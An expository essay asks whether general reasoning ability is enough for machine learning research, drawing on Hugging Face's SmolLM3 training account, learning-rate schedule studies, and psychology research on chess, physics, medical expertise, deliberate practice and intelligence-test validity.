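# Whether General Reasoning Ability Is Enough for Machine Learning Research

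## What the question asks

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, whereas older methods relied on rules that programmers wrote. Researchers in the field try to improve this learning with new model designs, new training methods and better data. Much of their work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

Some people expect that a sufficiently good reasoner, human or artificial, could do machine learning research well without long experience. Others think the research requires know-how that comes only from building systems and running experiments. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how its staff trained a small language model called SmolLM3, takes the second view, saying that "reasoning alone isn't enough." Whether that is true depends on what the research consists of, what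 counts as reasoning and, above all, what reasoning is supposed to be enough for.

### What a machine learning researcher does

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, which sets these parameters, the computer feeds the model text in fragments called tokens, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This error is called the loss. Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses and training does not adjust, such as how large each parameter adjustment should be. Scale refers to the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the computation they require, which is roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. SmolLM3, for example, has 3 billion parameters. Training it on 11 trillion tokens took nearly a month on 384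 graphics processors (GPUs).

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they work, and they described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. The loop starts with choosing a problem. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei treats this choice as a separate skill, which he equates with research taste, and thinks most people spend too little time on it. Wei himself left medical imaging for language after making little progress.

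The researcher next designs an experiment. This is usually an ablation, in which the researcher changes or removes one component and holds everything else fixed, so that any difference in the result must come from that component. Few teams have the compute to do this at full size. For SmolLM3, the standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs about a day and a half. The team ran more than a hundred ablations. Ablations and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

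Someone then has to write the code, run it and debug it. Owen's interviewees considered hypotheses and planning vital but quick, and said that implementation and debugging took most of the time, even for senior people. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. One category covers keeping systems running, which includes monitoring training runs, catching problems and restoring clusters of machines.

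Some of the worst bugs produce no error message. About a trillion tokens into training, SmolLM3's loss was still falling and the logs looked normal, but the model scored below its smaller predecessor at the same point. The team had already tested nearly every other difference between the two models, so they suspected the software that split the new model across two GPUs because it was too big for one. They trained a small model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. Both halves were starting from the same random numbers when they should have had different ones. The team fixed the bug with a few lines of code and restarted training from the beginning.

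The last step of the loop is interpreting the results, which overlaps with debugging. Before finding that bug, Hugging Face had compared optimizers, the rules that turn measured errors into parameter adjustments. A newer one called Muon beat the standard AdamW in a 1-billion-parameter model when the team tuned it well, but at 3 billion its training runs broke down more often. The team has not confirmed whether Muon failed at the larger size or the bug spoiled the test. One of Owen's interviewees raised the same difficulty about delegating work to an AI agent (an AI model that acts over many steps, writing code and running it). If the agent reports that a method failed, the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake.

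Wei also counts writing papers and publicising them among a researcher's skills. These skills matter to a career, but the dispute over reasoning is mostly about the loop.

### One decision, in detail

The learning rate is the hyperparameter that sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, the loss rises sharply and may never recover. The best value also changes during a run, so researchers vary the rate on a schedule. For years the standard was cosine decay, in which the rate climbs briefly and then falls along a smooth curve until the end of the run. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in the last stretch, so researchers don't have to decide the run's length in advance. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the constant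 phase often lasts weeks or even months, so a poor setting can waste a lot of computing time.

Suppose a researcher trains a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens using a new schedule, and the final loss is lower than with the old schedule. The laboratory is about to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes a hundred times the computation. Should the large run use the new schedule?

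The gain may not be real, because two runs that differ only in their random starting point end with slightly different losses. *Dobb* (2026), a paper on training methods, repeated five runs of a 62-million-parameter model with a second starting point and estimated a standard deviation of about 0.003 in the final loss. An improvement of that size, seen once, could easily be luck. The comparison may also have been unfair. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested eleven optimizers and traced many published speedups over AdamW to poor tuning. Even the best alternatives were only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion parameters. Poor tuning can distort comparisons of schedules in the same way. Finally, the comparison may have been made too early. When Hugging Face compared cosine decay with warmup-stable-decay, cosine led through the constant phase, and warmup-stable-decay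 drew level only after its learning rate began to drop.

A gain that survives all that may still disappear at a hundred times the computation, but some gains last. *Decoupled Relative Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) gave different parts of a model their own schedules, tuned them on a small model, and still found a clear benefit in runs that used more than 200 times as much computation. *SOLAR* (2026) taught a program to adjust the learning rate during the training of 60-million-parameter models. With no further learning, the program beat tuned conventional schedules at every larger size up to 1 billion parameters.

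Schedule-free learning averages the model's parameters over time instead of lowering the learning rate. Its inventors left out momentum, a standard ingredient, because it hadn't helped in their early experiments on small models. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, found that the method broke down when each step processed a large batch of text, and that restoring momentum fixed this. How the repaired version compared with a well-tuned schedule that lowers the learning rate linearly depended on the length of the run. At 20 tokens per parameter, it did better on smaller models and slightly worse on larger ones. At 100, it did better at every size except the largest, 2 billion parameters. At 1,000, it did clearly better, and the conventional schedule needed a run 45% longer to match it on a 120-million-parameter model. The researcher in the example is working at 20 tokens per parameter, where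 a gain on the small model could well have disappeared on the large one.

Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that researchers can confidently drop a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps needs a longer test on something closer to the final model. So after the small-model result, the researcher still has to decide whether to adopt the schedule, drop it, or pay for a run of intermediate size.

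### General reasoning ability

General reasoning ability is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems by inference, whatever the subject. Psychologists use intelligence tests to estimate it in people. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain the pattern. In a varied set of tests, *g* typically accounts for roughly half of the differences between people's scores. It is a statistical summary and does not by itself establish that the brain has one general-purpose reasoning faculty.

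Raymond Cattell later split general ability in two. Fluid intelligence is the ability to work out something new, and psychologists test it with puzzles such as finding the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Crystallized intelligence is what a person has already learned and can apply, and psychologists test it with vocabulary questions, among others. General reasoning ability, as the term is used here, is close to fluid intelligence. A high overall IQ score is an imperfect guide to it because most such scores mix the two. Domain knowledge, meaning the facts, patterns and methods particular to one field, resembles crystallized intelligence but is much narrower. It includes details that IQ tests don't cover, such as how long to warm up a learning rate. Cattell also thought that people build up crystallized intelligence by using fluid intelligence to learn. On that view, someone with high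 fluid intelligence but no knowledge of a field is unusually well placed to acquire it.

For an AI model, the nearest counterpart is performance on novel problems, but it is hard to know which problems are novel to the model. A language model has trained on a large share of the world's public text, so when it answers correctly, it may have inferred the answer or recalled something similar. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, are meant to avoid this problem by being unlike familiar material. Even so, nobody can test a language model that can reason but has no knowledge, because models acquire both through training.

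Some writers use "reasoning" more broadly. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research jobs demand much more than abstract reasoning. It counts any purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work as abstract reasoning, including coding and report-writing, and classifies only 6 of the 14 listed tasks of a medical scientist as needing nothing else. The other tasks also require physical work, equipment or coordination with other people. Under this definition, writing the code for a training run counts as reasoning, however much domain knowledge it takes. The argument may be right about laboratories, but it leaves open whether a good reasoner can do machine learning research without knowing the field.

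### Three readings of "enough"

On the strictest reading, reasoning is enough if the reasoner can do the research without field knowledge or experiments. A superb mathematician who had never seen a model train would then have to be able to make the schedule decision. As Defazio explains, the straight-line schedule comes from minimising a worst-case bound for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest point, and the same theory predicts the shape of real loss curves surprisingly well. But training a neural network is not a convex problem, and only real runs could show that the theory applied. The mathematician could propose a promising schedule and give good reasons to try it, but could not know whether it would beat the alternatives at a billion parameters, so on this reading reasoning does not seem to be enough.

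On a second reading of the question, the mathematician has documents and a laboratory. The mathematician can look up how other people's schedules performed, repeat the small run from several starting points, tune the old schedule as carefully as the new one, and train at a few sizes to see whether the gain grows or shrinks. *Dobb* uses a similar procedure for the learning rate itself, finding the best value at four small sizes, fitting a curve, and extending it to 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters. These steps don't obviously require years of practice. It is less certain that a first-timer would notice a suspicious result, as Hugging Face's staff did, and know which checks to skip. A tentative yes seems fair for this decision, but it may not hold for choosing a research problem.

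In a third sense, reasoning is enough if the reasoner can learn the rest at an acceptable cost, even after doing badly at first. Suppose an experienced researcher would settle the schedule question with one intermediate run, at a tenth of the cost of the large one, and the mathematician needs twenty. Those twenty runs cost twice as much as the large run they were meant to improve. A laboratory that trains one model would refuse to pay for them, while one that trains dozens might find the cost acceptable. Whether reasoning is enough in this sense depends on the budget and on how fast the mathematician learns.

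People who disagree about whether reasoning is enough are sometimes answering different questions. In context, Hugging Face's remark is about whether reasoning is enough without experiments. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific papers, which sound like ideal training text but can make small models worse, and recommends running many experiments. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect a clever newcomer with a cluster of GPUs to do well. The same guide also calls model training "a learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams improve the more often they train, which is a claim about how much practice it takes to learn.

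### The insufficiency argument

The case that general reasoning ability is not enough for machine learning research has six steps. Each of the first five comes with the kind of finding that would refute that step.

1. Good machine learning research needs domain knowledge. People or AI models that lacked such knowledge and did good research anyway would refute this.
2. That knowledge cannot be deduced and must come from experiment. A reasoner who could reliably predict from first principles, before any run, which changes would help at scale would refute it.
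3. It cannot all be read in documents. This is false if newcomers working only from papers, code and records decide as well as experienced researchers do.
4. It does not carry over from skill in other fields. Accomplished physicists or programmers who matched experienced machine learning researchers from the start would be the counterexample.
5. It is gained only by long practice with feedback. Newcomers who reached an expert standard within weeks, or by some route without feedback, would refute this.
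6. So a reasoner without that practice cannot do good research.

Steps 2 to 5 each rule out one way of getting the knowledge: working it out, reading it, bringing it from elsewhere, or picking it up quickly. All four steps must be true of the same knowledge. Some of what researchers know is probably not written down anywhere, and good research does need some domain knowledge, but the conclusion follows only if research needs the unwritten part. For example, researchers learned by experiment that small-scale gains often shrink at larger scale, but anyone can now read about it.

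The "cannot" in the last step is also stronger than most defenders of the view need. A newcomer who runs five times as many experiments to reach the same result has still done the research. A more modest conclusion, that reasoners without practice do worse or use more resources, would still hold despite a few brilliant exceptions.

Even in its strongest form, the argument counts against the first two readings of "enough" but not the third. Wei describes research as a skill that people can learn through practice, "much like sports or music". That supports step 5, but it also implies that someone who lacks the skill can acquire it. The six steps do not establish how long that takes or how much a strong reasoner can shorten the time.

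## What experts know that able newcomers do not

According to step 1 of the insufficiency argument, good machine learning research needs domain knowledge. Hardly anyone denies this outright, but people disagree about how much knowledge is needed and how far good reasoning can make up for a lack of it. Psychologists have studied the same question in other fields since the 1940s by comparing experts with beginners. They started with chess, which is a good test because anyone can learn the rules in an afternoon and the rest looks like pure reasoning.

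### Chess

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, recorded chess players of different strengths as they thought aloud about their next move. As Chase and Simon recount in *Perception in Chess* (1973), he found that masters looked at good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Masters did not search much deeper than weaker players, and they considered about as many moves, perhaps fewer.

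De Groot also showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and players below that level did much worse.

Chase and Simon tested whether chess masters simply have better memories by comparing a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. After one five-second look at a real middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters scattered the same pieces over the board at random, the master's lead disappeared. The master averaged about 2 pieces, the amateur 2.5 and the beginner 3. A better general memory would have given the master an advantage on both kinds of board.

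Chase and Simon's explanation was chunking. A chunk is a group of pieces that the player recognises as one familiar unit, much as a reader takes in a word without spelling it out. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but each item can be a whole chunk. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed the players placing the pieces. The players worked in quick bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Pieces within a burst usually defended each other, stood side by side or shared a colour, while pieces separated by a pause had such relations not much more often than chance. The master's first burst averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three types, including chains of pawns and the standard defensive formation around a castled king.

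One result did not fit the idea that everyone's short-term memory holds about the same number of chunks. The master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position, while the beginner recalled 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might combine chunks into larger structures, or might fill gaps using knowledge of how such positions usually look.

*Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, a later paper on the theory, estimates that a master has about 50,000 chunks in memory. The theory is also meant to explain de Groot's first finding. A familiar pattern brings to mind the moves that tend to work in it, so the master begins calculating from a good shortlist.

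Chess experts recall even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, though for two decades textbooks reported that experts lose their whole advantage on random material. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in all but one, which was Chase and Simon's own. An extra 400 points of chess rating, roughly the gap between a good club player and a master, went with about one more piece recalled on random boards and about five more on real ones.

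Experts outside chess also tend to recall scrambled material from their field better than novices do. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined 28 samples from fields including music, sport and programming. The correlation between expertise and recall of scrambled material was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correcting for unpublished weak results lowered it to 0.29. For programmers, who saw the lines of a program in shuffled order, the correlation was 0.36.

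This revision supports the chunking theory. Scrambling destroys any overall plan, but a few small familiar patterns still occur by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. Gobet and Simon reproduced the effect in a computer simulation that recalled random boards better as it learned more chunks from real games. So even the smaller advantage that experts keep on scrambled boards probably comes from knowledge of chess.

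### Physics problems

Remembering a position differs from solving a problem. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) studied how people decide, early in solving a problem, what kind of problem it is. They gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil and paper, each person sorted the problems by how they would solve them.

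Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and each made nearly the same piles when asked to sort again. Undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as two with rotating discs or two with blocks on slopes, while the doctoral students grouped problems governed by the same law. A problem about a spring and one about a block on a slope might look nothing alike but belong in the same pile because conservation of energy solves both. The doctoral students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

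In a second study the researchers wrote new problems so that a problem's appearance no longer indicated which law governed it. Two problems could be identical except for the question at the end. An undergraduate who had taken one mechanics course sorted entirely by appearance, and filed two problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A fourth-year physics student sorted by law but subdivided the groups by object, separating force problems with springs from those without. A doctoral student sorted by law with four mistakes, and a professor differed from the researchers on only one problem. The study had only one person at each of these levels, so the progression is weak evidence.

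The undergraduates knew the laws, since they had just finished a course on them, but they did not know how to tell which law a problem called for. If machine learning is similar, a newcomer may have read that a weakly tuned baseline can produce a false improvement and still not recognise a false improvement in their own results.

A later study suggests that the groups were less sharply divided than they looked. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. The better sorters in the calculus-based class overlapped heavily with physics graduate students, so some people apparently learn to see the underlying law within a course or two.

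### Working forward and working backward

Experts and novices also differ in how they get from the problem to the answer. Hambrick (1998), summarising work by the psychologist Jill Larkin and colleagues, uses the example of a block sliding down a slope. The task is to find the block's speed at the bottom, given the slope's length *l*, its angle *x* and the coefficient of friction *y*.

A novice typically works backward from the unknown, the speed *v*, and starts by finding an equation that contains it. If the block starts from rest, that equation is *v*² = 2*al*. The problem doesn't give the acceleration *a*, so the novice looks for an equation for *a* and finds that it depends on the total force. The force depends on gravity and friction, which the novice can calculate from the angle and the coefficient. The novice then goes back through the equations, filling in numbers.

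An expert starts from the given quantities, using the slope and friction to find the acceleration, *a* = *g*(sin *x* − *y* cos *x*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and then using the acceleration and length to find the speed. The expert uses the same equations as a newcomer but in the opposite order, often without stating them. *Models of Competence in Solving Physics Problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) describes computer models of both kinds of solver. The models differed in how they chose the next principle and how automatically they applied it.

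Novices use the more goal-directed method. *Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981), a review of this research, suggests that experts can work forward because they recognise the type of problem and already have a routine for it. When the problems get harder, experts return to planning back from the goal. Working forward also isn't a reliable sign of expertise in every field. Trafton and Reiser note that beginners in the programming language LISP tended to work forward, from the input data towards the result.

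What experts do on hard problems matters most for research, because nobody has a finished routine for a research problem. Even experts must use general methods for part of the problem, but their knowledge reduces how much they need them.

### The same lesson in early AI

The novice's method is called means-ends analysis. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built a program around it called the General Problem Solver. The program compared the present state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal.

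The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates this. Three discs are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to the rightmost peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

1. The main difference from the goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. The two smaller discs are on top of it, so the new goal is to move them to the middle peg.
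2. To move the medium disc there, the player must first get the smallest disc out of the way. Nothing prevents that, so the smallest goes to the right peg.
3. The medium disc goes to the middle, the smallest goes on top of it, and the largest is free to move to the right.
4. Two discs are still in the wrong place, and the same reasoning moves them in three more steps, for a total of seven.

These puzzles require no knowledge beyond their rules, which is why researchers liked them. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still treated means-ends analysis as a general description of how human thinking is organised, but added that explaining why people get better with practice requires a further mechanism.

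The general method failed on larger problems. In chess, a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 40 moves a side, which gives roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games. No computer can search them all, so a program needs knowledge of which moves to ignore. People also had to describe each new problem in a form the General Problem Solver could handle, including the available actions and the differences each would reduce. In research, finding that description is often a large part of the work.

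By 1974 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two founders of the field, preferred a "knowledge strategy" of finding better ways to represent and use particular facts to a "power strategy" of finding better general methods or faster computers. They also suggested that very intelligent people may owe their intelligence to what they know about organising knowledge, and that such people's general methods might be little different from a child's. If that is right, some of what an intelligence test measures as reasoning is a kind of knowledge.

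The best-known early success of the knowledge strategy was DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others began at Stanford in 1965. A chemist gave the program a compound's formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into, and the program tried to work out how the atoms were connected. Even a modest formula can fit thousands of arrangements. DENDRAL generated candidates systematically, used chemists' rules about how molecules break apart to exclude most of them, and ranked the rest by how well their predicted spectra matched the real one. On some families of compounds it performed about as well as specialists.

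Feigenbaum argued from such programs that an AI system's ability comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and secondarily from its method of inference. DENDRAL's inference was fairly simple, and the program improved as the team added knowledge of chemistry. Feigenbaum's argument is close to step 1 as a principle of engineering. DENDRAL gives less support to the later steps, because the chemists could put much of their knowledge into explicit rules. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, derived some rules from examples of spectra.

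Computer chess later complicated the lesson. The strongest programs of 1980 searched very widely but contained little chess knowledge, and they still lost to grandmasters. Chi and colleagues concluded in their review that raw power could overcome the advantage of knowledge "only at great cost, if at all". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining more than a hundred million positions a second, though its engineers had also built in a good deal of chess knowledge. Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero began with only the rules, played tens of millions of games against itself, and became stronger than any human.

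A system can do without human experts' knowledge of chess if it can search a huge number of moves or generate a huge amount of its own experience. Both were possible because a computer can try a chess move almost instantly. A machine learning researcher who lacks the knowledge to discard bad ideas can also search, but testing each guess takes GPU time.

### Doctors and the next patient

Medical educators also looked for a general method, hoping to teach it. For *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched physicians diagnose simulated patients. Their colleagues considered some of these physicians outstanding diagnosticians. Nearly all the physicians, outstanding or not, formed a few hypotheses within minutes and then gathered evidence to test them, so the method did not distinguish the good diagnosticians from the rest. A doctor who did well on one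 case often did badly on the next.

Studies of medical examinations have usually found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between a doctor's scores on different cases, a pattern known as case specificity. If success depended mostly on a general diagnostic skill, the correlations should have been much higher. Knowledge of the particular disease seems to matter more.

Chance can also lower the correlation. A single case is a very short test, so scores would vary from case to case even if a strong general skill existed. Examiners get more dependable results by averaging over many cases, which would not work if doctors had no stable differences in ability. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat "knowledge of machine learning" as one thing. A researcher who knows optimizers well may have ordinary judgement about training data, and on a new topic an experienced researcher's lead over an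 able newcomer may be smaller than you would expect from their years in the field.

### Did knowledge make the difference?

Most of these studies compare experts with non-experts, and the two groups differ in more than knowledge. Better reasoners may be more likely to take up chess or physics, learn it faster and stay with it. The patterns a chess master remembers could therefore be partly a result of reasoning ability. A proper test would train people chosen at random and see whether the new knowledge improved their play.

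An older finding partly separates the two. In 1978 Michelene Chi compared children who played chess well with adults who played less well. The adults remembered more digits, as adults normally do, but the children remembered more of the chess positions. General mental capacity favoured the adults, so the children's advantage must have come from something specific to chess. This explains their memory for positions, but not how they became good players.

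Chess skill is correlated with reasoning ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning. Squaring that correlation shows that reasoning scores statistically account for about 6% of the differences in skill. A correction to the paper (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2018) reduced the average correlation across four kinds of mental ability from 0.24 to 0.22. The result for fluid reasoning held up, but the correlations with crystallized intelligence and processing speed were no longer statistically significant.

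The link was stronger among young players and less skilled ones. In the original analysis it was 0.32 for young players and 0.11 for adults, and 0.32 for players without an official rating and 0.14 for those with one. We would expect this if reasoning matters most at the start and knowledge gradually becomes more important. Anders Ericsson, the psychologist known for his work on deliberate practice (repeated work on chosen tasks with feedback), held a similar view.

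Burgoyne and colleagues point out that the data can't separate the effect of age from the effect of skill, because most young players in the studies were unrated and all the adults were rated. Skill was also measured differently, with a chess test for unrated players and tournament results for rated ones. And the rated players within each study were unusually similar in strength, which lowers any correlation between reasoning and skill because there is little difference in skill to explain.

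People who take up chess are also somewhat selected for intelligence before they start. Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017) found in *Checking the academic selection argument* that chess players outscore people who don't play on skills related to intelligence. In the five studies in the 2016 analysis that measured full IQ, the average was about 120, compared with 100 in the general population. Machine learning researchers are probably a selected group too, so a weak link between reasoning and success among them would not show that reasoning is unimportant to the work.

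The correlation of 0.24 is also not evidence against step 1, because it describes how skill varies among people who have already learned some chess. Even a correlation of 0.8 would not mean that a brilliant person who had never studied the game could compete with a master. The chess data show that general ability is related to expertise, but the insufficiency argument does not assume otherwise.

### With documents, a laboratory and time

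None of these studies includes a person who performed at an expert level without knowledge of the field, which would refute step 1. AlphaZero comes closest, but it had to acquire its own knowledge first. Although the evidence comes from chess, physics and medicine, it makes it very likely that machine learning research needs domain knowledge too.

This settles little for the second reading of "enough", where a good reasoner has documents and a laboratory, because such a person can look up a great deal. The physics students are a more worrying precedent, because they had the relevant laws available and still didn't see which one applied. But they had no pencil and spent half a minute on each problem, while a newcomer to a laboratory has weeks and can test a wrong idea and drop it. Hugging Face's staff found their training bug largely by elimination. An able newcomer could have reasoned the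 same way, but would probably have thought of fewer suspects at first and spent more GPU time on the wrong ones. So on the second reading step 1 is true, but it mostly means that the good reasoner works more slowly and uses more compute, unless some of the necessary knowledge is missing from the documents and impractical to rediscover.

On the third reading, where the reasoner may learn the rest with an acceptable amount of time and compute, the need for knowledge is an objection only if there is too much to learn. Fifty thousand chess patterns would take years to acquire, but the experts in the physics study were only doctoral students, and some of Mason and Singh's first-year students sorted problems about as well as graduate students did. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for machine learning, where a researcher might need far fewer patterns than a chess master but has to learn many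 of them through training runs.

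## How much practice and ability each contribute

Step 5 of the insufficiency argument is that people gain the knowledge they need for good research only through long practice with feedback. Almost everyone agrees that practice helps, but they disagree about whether someone with unusually strong reasoning ability can manage with much less of it. Psychologists have studied practice and ability for decades, mostly separately, and still dispute the size of each effect.

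### The violinists

Much of the case for practice goes back to one study of music students, *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993). Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin which violin students might have international careers as soloists, and recruited ten of them. They added ten good violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower entry standards and mostly trained teachers. The three groups were similar in age and had the same mix of women and men.

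Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin. By age 18 the best group had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good group for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten older professionals from two leading Berlin orchestras gave estimates that averaged 7,336 hours. All the groups had started at about the age of eight, so the best students' higher total came from practising more each week.

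The practice totals are probably too high. When the students kept a diary for a week, they recorded about five hours less practice than they had estimated for a typical week. But all three groups overestimated by similar amounts, so the ranking of the groups could still be right. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that practice largely explains differences in performance, even among experts, and they rejected any important role for innate ability, apart from height and body size in some sports.

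Deliberate practice is a specific kind of practice in which the learner is trying to improve, the task suits what the learner already knows, immediate feedback shows what went wrong, and the learner can repeat the same or a similar task. Ideally a teacher chooses the tasks and diagnoses the errors. Work rarely meets these conditions. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter gets several hundred chances to bat.

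Years on the job are a poor measure of deliberate practice because people at work tend to avoid mistakes by sticking with methods they trust. Ericsson and colleagues cite typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once their employer paid a bonus for better performance. They had evidently stopped improving long before they reached their limit.

Most machine learning research is also work in this sense. A large training run is more like the baseball game. SmolLM3's run, for example, took nearly a month and produced one model. The hundred or so earlier ablations were closer to batting practice, although the team ran them to choose settings, not to train its staff.

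### A replication and a dispute over definitions

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin study with 39 violinists in Cleveland, Ohio. This time the interviewers did not know which group a violinist belonged to, and the violinists did not know the study's purpose. The Berlin participants had heard the purpose before they gave their estimates, which could have influenced their answers.

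By age 18 the best Cleveland violinists had practised for an average of 8,224 hours, the good ones for 9,844 and the less accomplished ones for 4,558. The weakest group had still practised less than the other two, but the best violinists had not practised more than the good ones. Group differences in practice accounted for 26% of the variance (a measure of how much individuals differ), compared with 48% in Berlin. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Berlin figure compares the top two groups combined with the third.

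Neither study was large. The Cleveland students had also placed in many more competitions than the Berlin students, so they may have been better players overall, and practice may distinguish players less at a higher level. The Berlin groups were also less distinct than their averages suggest. According to Macnamara and Maitra, Ericsson later reported a 95% interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours for the best group, and the average for the next-best group falls well within it.

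The evidence from other fields is similarly mixed. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies. Practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music (23% according to Macnamara and Maitra), 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. It also explained more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency, and research is closer to the unpredictable kind.

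Ericsson objected that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, he and Kyle Harwell wrote that the 1993 study had defined it as solitary practice directed by a qualified teacher. But that study's interviewers in Berlin had simply asked about practicing alone. Macnamara and Maitra quote other papers in which Ericsson allowed deliberate practice to be designed by the performers themselves. Among their own violinists, practice designed by a teacher accounted for 23% of the variance, slightly less than practicing alone, and the violinists rated it less useful.

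Under the strict definition of deliberate practice, the theory explains little about skill in machine learning research. The field has few teachers who set research exercises and correct them, so hardly any researchers, even good ones, have done much deliberate practice. The looser definition covers researchers who set themselves problems and check the results, but under that definition the evidence that practice explains most differences in skill is weak.

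None of these percentages shows that anyone can succeed without practice. Every violinist in both studies had played for at least ten years. If all the researchers in a laboratory had exactly five years of practice, practice would account for none of the differences between them, even if nobody could do the job without it. Step 5 is about whether people need practice, but the studies mostly measure how much extra practice accounts for differences between people who have already practiced a lot.

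### Intelligence tests and job performance

The research on ability has a similar problem, which psychologists have argued about at length. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on how employers choose staff, and put the correlation between intelligence test scores and later job performance at 0.51. That figure is for jobs of medium complexity and comes from data on more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled jobs.

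These are the observed correlations after two corrections, one for errors in measuring performance and one for range restriction, which occurs when the people in a study are more alike than the people it is meant to describe.

Suppose a researcher's output depends partly on reasoning ability and partly on everything else, such as knowledge, effort and luck. Suppose also that, in the general population, differences in ability make output vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and everything else makes it vary with a standard deviation of 17.3. Squaring these gives variances of 100 and about 300, so ability accounts for 100 out of 400, or a quarter of the variance in output. The correlation between ability and output is the square root of that, 0.5.

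If a laboratory hires only people with an IQ above 110, roughly the top quarter of the population, the spread of IQ among its staff is about half as wide. Ability then makes their output vary by only 5 points. It accounts for 25 out of 325, or 8%, of the variance in output, and the correlation between IQ and output falls to 0.28. An extra 15 points of IQ still adds 10 points of output, but the staff differ less in ability, so the other causes explain more of the differences in their output.

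The correction works backwards from 0.28 to 0.5, which is right for this laboratory. A second laboratory might instead choose the top quarter of applicants by interview, with interview scores that correlate 0.5 with IQ. That would reduce the spread of IQ by only about a tenth, and the correlation among the staff would be about 0.46, ignoring anything else the interviewers pick up on. A psychologist who corrected this figure as though the spread had halved would get 0.72, which is far too high.

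Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that earlier analysts made this kind of mistake. Those analysts had worked out the correction from studies of job applicants, where employers often used the test itself to decide whom to hire, and then applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom employers had usually chosen in some other way. Without the unjustified corrections, the estimate fell from 0.51 to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which used only studies from this century, lowered it further, to 0.22, based on 153 samples with 40,740 people.

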